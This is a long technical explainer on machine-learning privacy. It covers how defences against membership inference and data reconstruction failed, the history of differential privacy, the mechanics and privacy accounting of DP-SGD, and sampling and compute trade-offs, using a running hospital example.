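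Training on slightly shifted copies of each image, a common remedy for overfitting, made the leak worse. It raised accuracy on new images from 49.7% to 58.7% here and weakened the usual attacks. But it also fitted the model to the shifted copies, so an attacker who queried the model with such copies did better than the usual attack had done on the model trained without them.

Some regularisers aim to prevent attackers from recovering faces. Their designers believed they worked by making the model's internal values depend less on the training images. Torp and colleagues tested this on a face-recognition model. Without a defence, a separate network identified the right person from 88.2% of the recovered images. A defence called BiDO lowered this to 78.0%, but a version that reduced the dependence far more lowered it only to 81.5%.

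One study found that the more protection these defences gave, the easier the models were to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to an image. The study's own defence exploits this trade-off, and it cut the share of identifiable faces from 84% to 6.5%. A hospital that used it for scans might protect its patients' privacy but make its diagnoses easier to tamper with.

### Hiding or distorting confidence scores

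Many membership attacks use the probabilities that a classifier returns with its labels. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning* (2021) calls defences that hide or alter these probabilities confidence score masking. These defences are appealing because they don't require retraining the model.

MemGuard (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) is a well-known example. The defender trains a membership classifier, then adjusts each set of probabilities until the classifier does no better than guessing. If the model gives a scan a 97% chance of showing pneumonia, MemGuard might report 80%. It never changes which label is most likely, so the diagnosis stays the same, and it limits the average size of the adjustment. In Jia and colleagues' tests, MemGuard balanced privacy and usefulness better than earlier defences.

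But an attacker can ignore the probabilities. Choquette-Choo and colleagues sent the model many slightly altered copies of a record and checked how often its label changed. A model usually keeps its label under larger changes if it trained on the record, so the labels alone reveal roughly how confident it is. The table shows the accuracy of three attacks on models trained on Texas hospital records, where guessing would be right half the time:

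| Attack | No defence | With MemGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether the label is correct | 73.9% | 73.9% |
| Use the probabilities | 84.0% | 50.0% |
| Use the labels of altered copies | 80.3% | 80.3% |

The third attack used 10,000 queries per record. On CIFAR-10, about 2,500 queries, costing around 25 cents, were enough to match the best attack that used probabilities.

MemGuard had looked effective because the attackers in its original tests had learned from reference models without MemGuard. Jia and colleagues had also tried attackers who trained classifiers that were harder to fool, but these still relied on the model's output probabilities. To catch this mistake, Choquette-Choo and colleagues suggest comparing an attack that uses probabilities with one that only checks whether the predicted label is correct. If the first does worse, the defence is probably hiding evidence of membership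 that an attacker can find elsewhere.

### Filtering what a model outputs

A language-model service can compare its output with the training data and block exact copies. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) built a filter that does this one token at a time. Whenever the next token would complete a sequence found in the training data, the model must choose a different token.

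The filter stopped every exact copy, but the model still produced near copies with small changes in wording, spacing or punctuation. A user could also ask for the text in a different style. A patient's letter in all capitals, for example, would no longer match the original but would reveal just as much.

A filter can even create a leak. Debenedetti and colleagues point out that when a filter refuses to output a string, an attacker can infer that the string is in the training data. They showed that this could be used to recover secret cryptographic keys that the model had not memorised. Once the hospital publishes the parameters, anyone can also run the model without the filter.

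### Disguising the training data

A hospital could disguise its scans before training instead of protecting the model. InstaHide, which Huang, Song and colleagues introduced in 2020, blends each private image with several others and then flips the sign of each pixel value at random. For example, a pixel value of 0.3 has an equal chance of becoming −0.3 or staying at 0.3. The results look like noise, but a network can still learn from them.

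Carlini, Deng and colleagues broke InstaHide within months. They first ignored the signs of the pixel values, which undid most of the disguise because 0.3 and −0.3 have the same size. They then trained a network to recognise which disguised images contained the same private image. Each private image appeared in many different blends, so they could treat the blends as equations and solve for the private images. InstaHide's designers had published 5,000 disguised images as a challenge, and the attack recovered recognisable versions of the 100 private images behind them.

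GHOST (Feng et al., 2026) applies a related idea to text in federated learning. It replaces each token with one that has a different meaning but a similar embedding, chosen to keep the model's internal values close to those for the original text. The strongest gradient-inversion attacks recovered fewer than 2% of the original tokens, and GHOST also resisted attackers who knew exactly how it worked. This is better evidence than InstaHide had when it appeared, but it covers only the attacks that Feng and colleagues tried.

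Other defences disguise the gradient itself. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) adds only noise that is perpendicular to the gradient. For example, if the true gradient is (3, 4), adding the perpendicular noise (−8, 6) gives (−5, 10). This still points partly in the original direction, so training continues to reduce the loss. DP-SGD adds noise in every direction, which can disrupt training more.

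Ren and Zhang tested their method on image collections, including chest X-rays, against five existing attacks. An attacker who knows the method could instead search for an image whose gradient is at the expected angle to the gradient the hospital sent. The method also changes the course of training little, so the finished model may memorise about as much as it would have without the noise.

### A recent defence for fine-tuning

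Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed TRAP to stop language models from memorising personal details during fine-tuning, without anyone having to mark those details first. The hospital splits its letters at random into two halves and trains a reference model on one of them. It then trains the model it plans to release on the other half, adding a penalty for each token:

penalty = w × max(0, log p − log p_ref)

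Here p is the probability that the model being trained gives the correct token, p_ref is the probability that the reference model gives it, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If both models give "pressure" a 90% chance of following "blood", there is no penalty. If the model gives Mary's diagnosis a 20% chance and the reference model gives it 1%, the difference in logarithms is about 3, so the penalty at w = 2 is about 6. At w = 1, the penalty cancels the token's usual effect on training, and at w = 2 the penalty reverses that effect.

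For a 70-million-parameter model fine-tuned on student essays, the table gives the AUC of the most successful of four membership tests on the personal details. LoRA, a common way to fine-tune with fewer computing resources, freezes the original model and trains a small number of added parameters.

| Defence | Loss on new essays | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 3.48 | 0.81 |
| LoRA | 3.36 | 0.61 |
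| TRAP | 3.52 | 0.58 |
| TRAP with LoRA | 3.37 | 0.59 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 3.73 | 0.59 |

TRAP with LoRA leaked about as little as differential privacy and predicted new essays much better. LoRA alone did almost as well on the essays but was less competitive on clinical cases. On those cases, a larger model had a loss of 2.28 with no defence, 2.92 with TRAP at its strongest setting and 4.57 with differential privacy at ε = 8. TRAP had a slightly higher AUC than differential privacy (0.62 compared with about 0.55), but the difference means little with only 20 training cases.

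These results are strong, but the tests used attacks that were not adapted to TRAP. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested TRAP against an attacker who trains their own reference models, as in LiRA. MemGuard also looked strong before anyone adapted an attack to it.

Kaplan, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Cautionary Tale* that most defences against membership inference rely on additional data, and argue that the privacy of this data needs checking too. In TRAP, this data is the reference half, whose letters influence the released model through the reference model's probabilities, so the hospital should also test for leaks about those patients.

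### What happened when researchers retested five defences

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, retested five defences that had seemed to offer good privacy without the accuracy cost of differential privacy:

- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a chosen level.
- HAMP trains the model to be less confident and also disguises its probabilities.
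- SELENA, the method of Tang and colleagues, trains several models on different parts of the data. For each record, it combines the predictions of models that did not train on that record, and then trains the final model on these predictions.
- Data-free distillation trains one model on the private images, uses it to create artificial ones, and trains the released model on those.
- Self-supervised learning learns features from images without using their labels, then trains a simple classifier on the features.

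Aerni and colleagues found that earlier tests of these defences averaged over all records, which hid the risk to the most exposed people. The tests also used weak attacks that were not adapted to the defence, and compared the defences with versions of DP-SGD that had not been properly tuned for accuracy.

The researchers measured the leak for the most exposed records using canaries, such as mislabelled images, which a model can fit only by memorising them. The right canary depends on the defence. For example, if a model learns features without labels, a wrong label cannot show whether it memorised the image during that stage. The researchers also adapted the LiRA attack to each defence.

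With these changes, they found that earlier tests had underestimated the leak by about a factor of ten. None of the five defences could compete with DP-SGD tuned for high accuracy. DP-SGD reached that accuracy by using so little noise that its ε was too large to give a useful guarantee. Its advantage in these tests must therefore have come from its training method, which limits the size of each record's gradient and so reduces the influence of the unusual records that would otherwise affect the model most.

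### How differential privacy came to be adopted

Differential privacy began as an answer to similar failures in the protection of published statistics. In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Dinur and Nissim considered a database with one secret bit per person, such as whether they have an infection. A server answers questions about how many people in a chosen group are infected, but adds an error to each answer. The attacker asks about many random groups, then looks for a list of bits that fits all the answers.

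Dinur and Nissim proved that this recovers almost the whole database if the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people. With 10,000 patients the square root is 100, so errors of two or three patients would protect almost nobody. The database's operator therefore has to add substantial noise to the answers or limit the number of questions. Three years later, Dwork and her colleagues published the definition of differential privacy, which let operators calculate how much noise was enough.

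In 2008, Homer and colleagues showed that even averages could reveal who took part in a genetic study. Jia and colleagues call this the first membership inference attack. For each genetic variant, the attacker calculates:

evidence = |y − frequency in the population| − |y − frequency in the study|

The value of y is 0, 0.5 or 1 for a person with no, one or two copies of the variant. Suppose Mary carries two copies of a variant with a frequency of 0.30 in the population and 0.31 in the study. The difference is 0.70 − 0.69 = 0.01, which is almost no evidence by itself, but the sum over hundreds of thousands of variants can show that she took part. The US National Institutes of Health responded by removing such averages from open access.

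By then, researchers had begun to apply differential privacy to machine learning. Blum, Dwork and colleagues showed in 2005 how to run several standard learning algorithms using only noisy answers to database queries. In 2008, Chaudhuri and Monteleoni published two private methods for logistic regression. One adds noise to the finished parameters, and the other adds a random term to the loss before training. Their proofs hold only for a convex loss, which neural networks don't have.

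Adding noise to each gradient avoids this restriction, but the privacy losses add up over thousands of steps. In *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), Abadi, Chu and colleagues combined noisy gradients with a privacy accountant that gave a much smaller total. Their method became the standard form of DP-SGD. Open-source libraries, including Google's TensorFlow Privacy in 2019 and Meta's Opacus in 2020, then saved developers from having to write the algorithm themselves.

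The largest public test was the 2020 US census. In earlier censuses, the Census Bureau had protected people by swapping some households' records between areas. To check whether this was still enough, it tried to reconstruct individual records from its published 2010 tables. It recovered the exact block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of 46% of the population, and could correctly identify 17% by linking the results to commercial databases. The Bureau therefore adopted differential privacy for 2020.

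Demographers and tribal organisations objected that noise would distort figures for small communities. Alabama sued in 2021, partly because it needed accurate figures to redraw its voting districts, but the judges refused to stop the plan. After complaints about a trial version, the Bureau increased the total ε for the redistricting data from 12.2 to 19.61, which made the figures more accurate but weakened the privacy guarantee.

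The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper questioned whether the Bureau's experiment had shown a serious threat. They argued that many of the matches could have been chance, because a guess based on common ages and races is often right. Jayaraman and Evans made a similar point when they compared attribute inference with imputation. Chance matches are a good reason to doubt the 46% figure as a measure of harm, but they do not affect Dinur and Nissim's proof that enough accurate statistics will reveal individual records.

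In March 2025, the US standards agency NIST published *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226). By then, enough products advertised differential privacy that buyers needed help judging whether a particular guarantee was meaningful.

### The case for each approach

The history above suggests that researchers came to prefer differential privacy because its guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet and holds whatever else the attacker knows. MemGuard had neither property. The guarantees for several releases also combine into a known limit on the total privacy loss, whereas a hospital that tests each version of its model separately can miss what an attacker could learn by comparing the versions.

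Differential privacy also does not depend on keeping the method secret. Before 2020, the Census Bureau kept the details of its swapping secret, so researchers could not tell how much it distorted the figures. In 2020, the Bureau could publish its algorithm and noise levels without weakening anyone's protection, as long as the random numbers stayed secret.

Supporters of other defences reply that the guarantee is stronger than most people need. It covers an attacker who knows every other record and has unlimited computing power, and a hospital may never face such an attacker. Protecting against one reduces accuracy, which can also harm patients. Help Net Security's *The privacy panic around machine learning is overblown* reports a study by Josep Domingo-Ferrer, one of the critics of membership inference discussed earlier. The study finds that trained models are less threatening than current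 discussions suggest. On this view, a defence that preserves accuracy and withstands realistic attacks is the better choice.

They can also point out that developers often choose an ε so large that it guarantees almost nothing. Choquette-Choo and colleagues needed ε above 100 to match the accuracy of an undefended model, though starting from a model trained on other data reduced the loss of accuracy considerably. A hospital that uses such a large ε is relying on tests rather than the guarantee, just as it would with TRAP, so it should choose whichever method performs better in those tests.

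The test results conflict. DP-SGD with little noise beat all five defences in Aerni and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers. In one of Ustaomeroglu and colleagues' experiments, 1% of the fine-tuning records contained a random number that a model could learn only by memorising it. When the noise was small enough to keep the loss low, differential privacy left these numbers about as exposed as LoRA did, with an AUC of 0.71 to 0.76. TRAP brought the AUC close to that of an untrained model and barely raised the loss. TRAP may therefore be the better choice for fine-tuning on a small dataset, unless an attack adapted to it succeeds.

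The possibility of a better attack matters most to a hospital that publishes its model's parameters, because it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. A hospital that runs the model only as a private service can withdraw it when a better attack appears, so it can more reasonably rely on a well-tested defence that lacks a guarantee.

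## Training a model with differential privacy

To give its patients a mathematical guarantee of privacy, the hospital has to change how it trains the model. For neural networks, the usual method is DP-SGD, which limits the size of each record's gradient and adds noise to every update.

### One training step

Before training, the hospital chooses a clipping norm C, a noise multiplier σ, a sampling rate q and a number of steps. At each step, its software does the following:

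1. Sample a batch by including each record with probability q, independently of all the others.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip any gradient g that is longer than C by multiplying it by C / ‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Leave shorter gradients unchanged.
4. Add the clipped gradients together.
5. Add noise to each entry of the sum, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σC.
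6. Divide by the expected batch size, multiply by the learning rate and subtract the result from the parameters.
7. Add the step to the privacy accountant's running total.

Suppose C = 1 and σ = 1, and the batch contains two scans with gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The gradient (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The other has length 0.5, so clipping leaves it unchanged. The sum of the two resulting gradients is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise draw is (−0.2, 0.5), the noisy sum is (0.7, 0.9), and dividing by an expected batch size of 2 gives (0.35, 0.45). Ordinary training would have used the plain average, (1.65, 1.8).

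Clipping without noise would not protect anyone. An attacker who knows the scan with gradient (0.3, −0.4) could subtract that gradient from the sum and get (0.6, 0.8). This vector points in the same direction as the other scan's unclipped gradient, and some gradient inversion attacks need only the direction.

Noise without clipping would not be enough either, because a scan with a gradient of (3,000, 4,000) would stand out from noise with a standard deviation of 1. Clipping limits every gradient to a length of at most C, so no scan can change the sum by more than C, and the hospital can calculate how well the noise hides a change of that size. At σ = 1, the attacker has the same task as with the noisy patient count in the previous section, and is right at most 69% of the time after one step.

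The divisor is the expected batch size because the actual size depends on whether the sample included Mary's scan.

### How random sampling strengthens the guarantee

At a sampling rate of 1%, Mary's scan is absent from 99 steps in 100, and those steps reveal nothing about it. The attacker doesn't know which steps include the scan, and this uncertainty strengthens the guarantee. The effect is called privacy amplification by sampling.

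Suppose a step that is certain to use her scan has privacy parameters ε₀ and δ₀. When the software samples at random, the probability that the noisy sum falls in a set E is

(1 − q) × Pr[E, her scan not in the batch] + q × Pr[E, her scan in the batch]

where each probability assumes the condition after the comma. The first probability is the same as if the hospital had never had her scan. The second is at most e^ε₀ times the first, plus δ₀. The whole expression is therefore at most 1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1) times the probability without her scan, plus qδ₀. The swapped inequality holds too, so the step has

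ε = ln(1 + q(e^ε₀ − 1)) and δ = qδ₀

With ε₀ = 1 and q = 0.01, ε falls to about 0.017. The hospital must keep the contents of each batch secret, because an attacker with a log of the batches would know which steps to examine.

### Adding up the privacy loss

Training repeats the step thousands of times, and the privacy losses compose. In their 2016 paper on DP-SGD, Abadi and colleagues illustrated the problem with q = 0.01, σ = 4, 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. For a hospital with 50,000 scans, this would mean batches of about 500, with each scan used about 100 times. The value of ε depends heavily on the method of calculation:

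| Method | ε for the whole run |
|---|---|
| Simple composition | about 220 |
| Advanced composition | 9.3 |
| Moments accountant | 1.26 |
| Privacy loss distribution | about 0.95 |

The noise, the model and the attacker's real chances are the same in every row. Only the mathematics improves.

Simple composition adds the ε and δ of each step. At σ = 4, a step that is certain to use Mary's scan has ε₀ ≈ 1.18 for δ₀ = 10⁻⁷. Sampling lowers the step's ε to about 0.022 and its δ to about 10⁻⁹, so 10,000 steps add up to ε ≈ 220 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

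This sum assumes the worst outcome at every step. In practice, noise that makes her presence look more likely at one step is often offset by noise that makes it look less likely at another. Advanced composition, which Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan proved in 2010, accounts for this, and its total grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps when ε is small. Abadi and colleagues used it to calculate a total of about 9.3.

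Advanced composition still uses only each step's ε and δ. The moments accountant, which Abadi and colleagues introduced, uses the shape of the noise as well. It tracks averages of powers of the likelihood ratio P/Q, the probability of an output with Mary's scan divided by its probability without it. Rényi differential privacy, which Mironov proposed in 2017, expresses the same idea through a quantity called the Rényi divergence:

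D_α = ln(average of (P/Q)^α) / (α − 1)

The average is over outputs of training without her scan. The order α, a number above 1, determines how much weight the rare, most revealing outputs receive. These divergences simply add up over the steps, and at the end the accountant converts the total:

ε = (number of steps) × D_α + ln(1/δ) / (α − 1)

It tries many values of α and keeps the smallest ε. For a small sampling rate and moderate α, one step of DP-SGD has D_α ≈ α × q² × (e^(1/σ²) − 1) / 2. In the example, that is about 0.0000032 × α per step, or 0.032 × α for the run. At α = 20, the two terms are about 0.645 and 0.606, which add up to 1.25. The exact calculation gives the 1.26 in the table.

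Converting Rényi divergences back to ε loses some precision. A privacy loss distribution avoids this by keeping the whole distribution of the privacy loss, ln(P/Q), instead of a few averages. The losses of successive steps add up, so the accountant can compute the distribution of their sum numerically with the fast Fourier transform. It then finds the smallest ε that satisfies the definition for the chosen δ. *Fast Privacy Loss Accounting for Random Allocation via Multiscale FFT* (Feldman and Shenfeld, 2026) describes this as now the standard approach.

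In the example it gives an ε of about 0.95, so a developer who needs only ε = 1.26 could use less noise than the moments accountant requires. The trade-off curve is close to a Gaussian one with μ = 0.25, which means the best possible attacker would guess correctly whether a record was in the training data only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

All these calculations assume that the attacker sees the noisy sum from every step, although a hospital normally releases only the final parameters. Keeping the intermediate steps secret may help in practice, but Annamalai showed in 2024 that it does not improve the guarantee for loss functions in general.

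### The mismatch between shuffled batches and the calculation

The amplification argument requires each record to enter each batch independently, which is called Poisson sampling. Most training software instead shuffles the dataset, cuts it into equal-sized batches and works through them. Shuffling is faster when a dataset is too large for memory, and much hardware runs best with fixed-size batches. Abadi and colleagues acknowledged that they shuffled in practice and assumed independent sampling to simplify the analysis. For years, other developers did the same and reported an ε that didn't hold for their procedure.

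Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, measured how much difference this could make. For one pass over the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is at most 1.96 with Poisson sampling and at least 10.994 with shuffling, which is almost the same as the 10.997 for going through the records in a fixed, known order. At σ = 1.3, ε is at most 0.031 with Poisson sampling and at least 0.26 with shuffling.

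Fixed batch sizes are the cause, because they let the attacker use other patients' records to find the batch containing Mary's. Suppose every batch has exactly 100 records, and every record except hers contributes −1 to the sum. Batches without her add up to −100. Her batch has only 99 other records, so it adds up to −98 if she contributes +1 and −99 if she contributes zero. Either sum differs from all the others, so with little noise the attacker can tell which step to examine, and most of the amplification is lost. Under Poisson sampling, her scan doesn't take another patient's place, so the attacker learns nothing from the other records in a batch about whether she is in it.

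Poisson sampling can be less private than even a fixed order. With the same noise and a large enough ε, it can have a larger δ, because it may by chance pick the same scan for many batches.

The shuffling result is a worst case over all possible datasets, so *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) tested the leak by attacking real training runs. The attacks found leaks of up to four times the ε that a Poisson calculation would report. For a small image classifier with a claimed ε of 1, the measured leak was at least 3.46 with batches of 100, but only 0.96 with batches of 1,000. Seeing a gap often required a strong attacker and small batches, so many models trained with shuffling may leak less than the theory allows, but their developers still cannot claim the ε they reported.

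Some code does not even shuffle properly. Annamalai and colleagues found two faulty ways of shuffling in 2.6% of public repositories for ordinary, non-private training. One forms the batches first and then shuffles only their order. With a claimed ε of 0.1, its actual ε was at least 1.0.

### Samplers that close the gap

The most direct remedy is to implement Poisson sampling and adapt it to hardware that needs fixed-size batches. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) sets a maximum batch size somewhat above the expected one, fills smaller batches with dummy records that contribute nothing, and cuts larger ones down at random. At the same σ, models trained this way were about as accurate as models trained with shuffling. Shuffling did worse when both methods had to meet the same small ε, because it needed more noise.

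*VaultGemma* (2025) shows that this is practical at scale. It describes a 1-billion-parameter language model that Google trained entirely with DP-SGD, over 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 text sequences. Sampling records as the training software loaded them caused no significant slowdown, and dummy records made up less than 2% of each batch.

Cutting batches down weakens privacy, though. If a batch is full, removing Mary's scan lets in another patient's scan that the software would have dropped. The sum then changes by two gradients instead of one, so the noise hides the change less well. Early analyses accounted for this by adding the risk of an overfull batch to δ. *Tighter Privacy Analysis for Truncated Poisson Sampling* (Ganesh, 2025) gave a less pessimistic calculation, which counts the doubled change only to the extent that batches are likely to overflow.

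In federated learning, the server may also see how many participants contributed to a batch, which the usual calculation assumes is secret. *Counting on Dummies* (Feldman, McMillan and Talwar, 2026) solves both problems by adding a random number of dummy records before anyone counts or cuts the batch. If Mary is absent, a dummy can then take her place instead of another patient. In the paper's tests, the extra privacy loss was below 1% once the average number of dummies matched the standard deviation of the batch size. With 50,000 scans and a sampling rate of 1%, that would mean about 22 dummies in a batch of 500.

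*Balls-and-Bins Sampling for DP-SGD* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) changed the sampler itself, putting each record in one batch chosen at random, independently of the other records. This is about as easy to implement as shuffling and also uses each record exactly once per pass. Unlike in shuffling, the batch sizes vary, so someone who knows which batches the other patients' records are in can't work out from that which batch Mary's is in. In the settings Chua and colleagues consider practical, the privacy guarantee was similar to or better than that of Poisson sampling.

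Random allocation generalises this by using each record in exactly k steps, chosen at random from the whole run. *Less Random, More Private* (Dong and Özgür, 2026) calls it balanced iteration subsampling and explains why less randomness can give more privacy. When noise is low, the privacy loss is roughly the number of times the software uses a record, divided by 2σ². In the example with 10,000 steps, Poisson sampling uses each scan 100 times on average, but uses about 3% of scans 120 times or more. The patients in those scans have the weakest protection, and the guarantee has to cover them. Random allocation uses every scan exactly 100 times. Across more than 60 realistic settings, it needed up to 9.6% less noise than Poisson sampling for the same guarantee. The advantage was in the low-noise settings that give the most accurate models.

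A hospital that adopts such a sampler also needs an accountant designed for it. In *Privacy Amplification Without Independence*, Che and Xu (2026) showed that a Poisson calculation remains valid for random allocation when it uses Rényi divergences of whole-number order and measures how visible a patient's presence is, not their absence. It is not valid for privacy loss distributions, which are now the standard method. Feldman and Shenfeld's accountant handles random allocation directly. In one demanding setting, where an accurate calculation had typically taken more than an hour on one processor core, it computed the sampler's privacy loss distribution in 0.012 seconds and lowered ε from 0.985 to 0.92 for the same noise.

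Neither better accounting nor better sampling can reduce the necessary noise indefinitely. Ertan and van Dijk (2026), in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD*, proved a lower limit for one pass over shuffled data in M steps:

σ ≥ 1 / √(2 ln M), or else an attacker can do much better than guessing

For 10,000 steps the threshold is about 0.23. Below it, an attacker who sees every update and knows the other records can keep both the false positive rate and the share of members they miss to about 27%. The threshold falls very slowly as the number of steps, M, grows. The same limit applies to balls-and-bins sampling, and to Poisson sampling up to a constant factor.

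### When to choose another method

DP-SGD needs a separate gradient for each record and a random sample at each step. Two other methods help when a developer can't provide one of these.

*Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced PATE, which works with any kind of classifier. The hospital could divide its 50,000 patients into 250 groups of 200 and train a separate model, called a teacher, on each group. The teachers would then vote on a label for each of a set of unlabelled public scans. The hospital would add random noise to the vote counts, train a new model, called the student, on the public scans with the winning labels, and release only the student.

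Mary's data affects one teacher, so removing it can move at most one vote from one label to another. If the noise comes from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ, each vote has an ε of 2γ. With γ = 0.05, that is 0.1 per vote, and 100 votes add up to 10. A bound based on the moments accountant gives less for the same votes:

ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ))

For T = 100 votes and δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is 1.0 + 4.8 = 5.8. PATE works well for a hospital that has suitable public scans and needs the teachers to label only a limited number of them. It works less well for rare conditions, because a condition that only one or two teachers have seen is unlikely to win a vote.

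The other method, DP-FTRL, is for cases where the trainer cannot sample data at random. For example, a company that trains a model on customers' phones can use only those that are charging and online, and it does not control which ones are. Without random sampling there is no amplification, so DP-SGD needs much more noise. *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across steps so that noise added at a later step cancels part of what earlier steps added.

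Two steps are enough to show the idea. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent noise draws. DP-SGD adds z₁ at step 1 and z₂ at step 2, so the parameters end up with the noise z₁ + z₂. If the developer instead adds z₂ − z₁/2 at step 2, half of the first draw cancels and the total is z₁/2 + z₂. But an attacker can now add half of the first update to the second. This removes z₁ and gives a second, fainter view of any record used at step 1. To protect that record equally well, the developer has to raise the standard deviation of both draws from 1 to √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The overall effect is still an improvement by the end:

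| Standard deviation of the noise in the parameters | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 1 | 1.41 |
| Correlated noise | 1.12 | 1.25 |

Matrix mechanisms extend this to thousands of steps by choosing a table of correlations that minimises the noise. *Gradient Descent with Linearly Correlated Noise* (2023) reports that both DP-FTRL and its matrix version do better than DP-SGD when there is no amplification. Pillutla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning*, say that companies already use such methods on a global scale. Developers who can sample at random can combine sampling with correlated noise, and *Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) calculates guarantees for doing so with balls-and-bins sampling.

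### What software libraries do

Few developers should write DP-SGD from scratch, because a mistake can weaken the guarantee without any visible sign. If the noise is too small, for example, the model trains better. Google's TensorFlow Privacy adds clipping and noise to existing training code, and its privacy calculator includes a reminder that the result assumes Poisson sampling. Opacus, which is for PyTorch models, can do the Poisson sampling itself, but this works well only if the software can access any record quickly, for instance because the whole dataset fits in memory.

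*JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google library that covers more of the process. It provides several samplers, pads batches with dummy records, clips each record's gradient, and generates independent or correlated noise, splitting the work across many machines if necessary. Its clipping function also returns the largest change one record can make to the sum, which helps prevent a mismatch between the clipping norm and the noise. It uses a separate Google library for privacy accounting, whose calculations cover truncated batches and several kinds of correlated noise. JAX-Privacy also includes tools for auditing a trained model.

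The library leaves the choice of sampler to the user, so a hospital could still shuffle its scans and report an ε calculated for Poisson sampling. Users must also design the canaries for an audit and the attack used to detect them, and decide how to divide the data and the model when training on several machines. The VaultGemma team took its clipping and noise from JAX-Privacy, but built truncated Poisson sampling into its own data pipeline and calculated ε with Google's accounting library. A hospital that combines components in this way has to check that its training code uses the sampler assumed in its ε calculation.

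## Limiting what privacy costs in accuracy and computing

The noise in DP-SGD makes a model less accurate, and recovering that accuracy usually takes much more computing. Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles pointed out in *TAN Without a Burn* (2023) that the use of very large batches had added computing to the trade-off between privacy and accuracy. A developer can limit the lost accuracy and extra computing by choosing the model size, batch size and number of steps carefully, or by starting from a model that someone else has trained on public data.

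### Why large models need large batches

DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the summed gradient, then divides by the batch size B. For a model with d parameters, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about

σC√d / B

A model with more parameters gets more noise, but the average of its clipped gradients is still never longer than C.

Google's VaultGemma has about a billion parameters, a σ of 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences. The square root of a billion is about 31,600, so the noise is about 0.04C long. With the same σ and a batch of 500, it would be about 39C long, at least 39 times as long as the gradient it is added to.

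Noise of that length would not necessarily stop the model from learning, because its standard deviation along any single direction, including the gradient's, would be only about 0.001C. The damage comes from random movement in all the other directions. A lower learning rate reduces this damage, because random movements at different steps partly cancel while the useful ones add up. But training then needs more steps, and each step weakens the privacy guarantee.

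Noise also makes the learning rate harder to choose. To save computing, developers often tune it on a small model and reuse it on a large one. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, show that the usual way of doing this fails with DP-SGD because the noise gets stronger relative to the gradient as a model's layers get wider, doubling when they are four times as wide. They therefore give the small model extra noise, for example twice as much if it is a quarter as wide. Once rescaled for each layer, the learning rate that suited the small model worked at least as well on the large model as a rate tuned directly on the large model.

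Larger batches do not help indefinitely. Doubling the batch would halve the noise in the average if σ stayed the same, but it also doubles the chance that a step uses Mary's scan, so σ has to rise to keep the same ε. When σ is small, it rises by well under a factor of two, and the larger batch is worthwhile. But when σ is already large, it has to almost double, which cancels most of the reduction in noise.

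The example in the previous section, with 50,000 scans, batches of 500, 10,000 steps and σ = 4, is already at that point. With batches of 1,000, σ would have to be about 7.9, so the hospital would double its computing to reduce the noise in the average by about 1%. To reduce it substantially, the hospital would need more patients, fewer steps or a larger ε.

### Dividing up a computing budget

Scaling laws predict a model's loss from its size and the amount of training, using results from many smaller training runs. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) derived such laws for private training in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*. They used 18 levels of noise to train BERT models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words.

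They assumed that noise affects the loss only through σ/B, which they call the noise-batch ratio. A run with σ = 1 and a batch of 1,000 should then behave like one with σ = 2 and a batch of 2,000. This let them use the same batch size in every run and calculate afterwards how other batch sizes would affect the loss.

The main advice for training with differential privacy is to use a much smaller model and much larger batches than usual. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best model size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. With ε between 1 and 10, a good number of training tokens per parameter was typically between 1,000 and 100,000, compared with the usual recommendation of about 20 without privacy.

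A developer who ignores this can waste most of the computing budget. McKenna and colleagues tried three configurations for a budget of 10¹⁹ operations and data from 10 million people. A model with 335 million parameters and batches of 1,295, which is close to the usual recommendation, did very badly at most values of ε. The other two were smaller models with larger batches. A configuration chosen with the scaling laws did about as well as the best of the three, using a fifth of the computation.

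Several combinations of model size, batch size and number of steps often gave nearly the same loss. McKenna and colleagues suggest picking the smallest model among them, because it takes the least computing to run after training. As ε increases, the best choice shifts slightly towards a larger model, smaller batches and more steps. But even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best number of tokens per parameter was closer to the best number at ε = 1 than to the best number for ordinary training.

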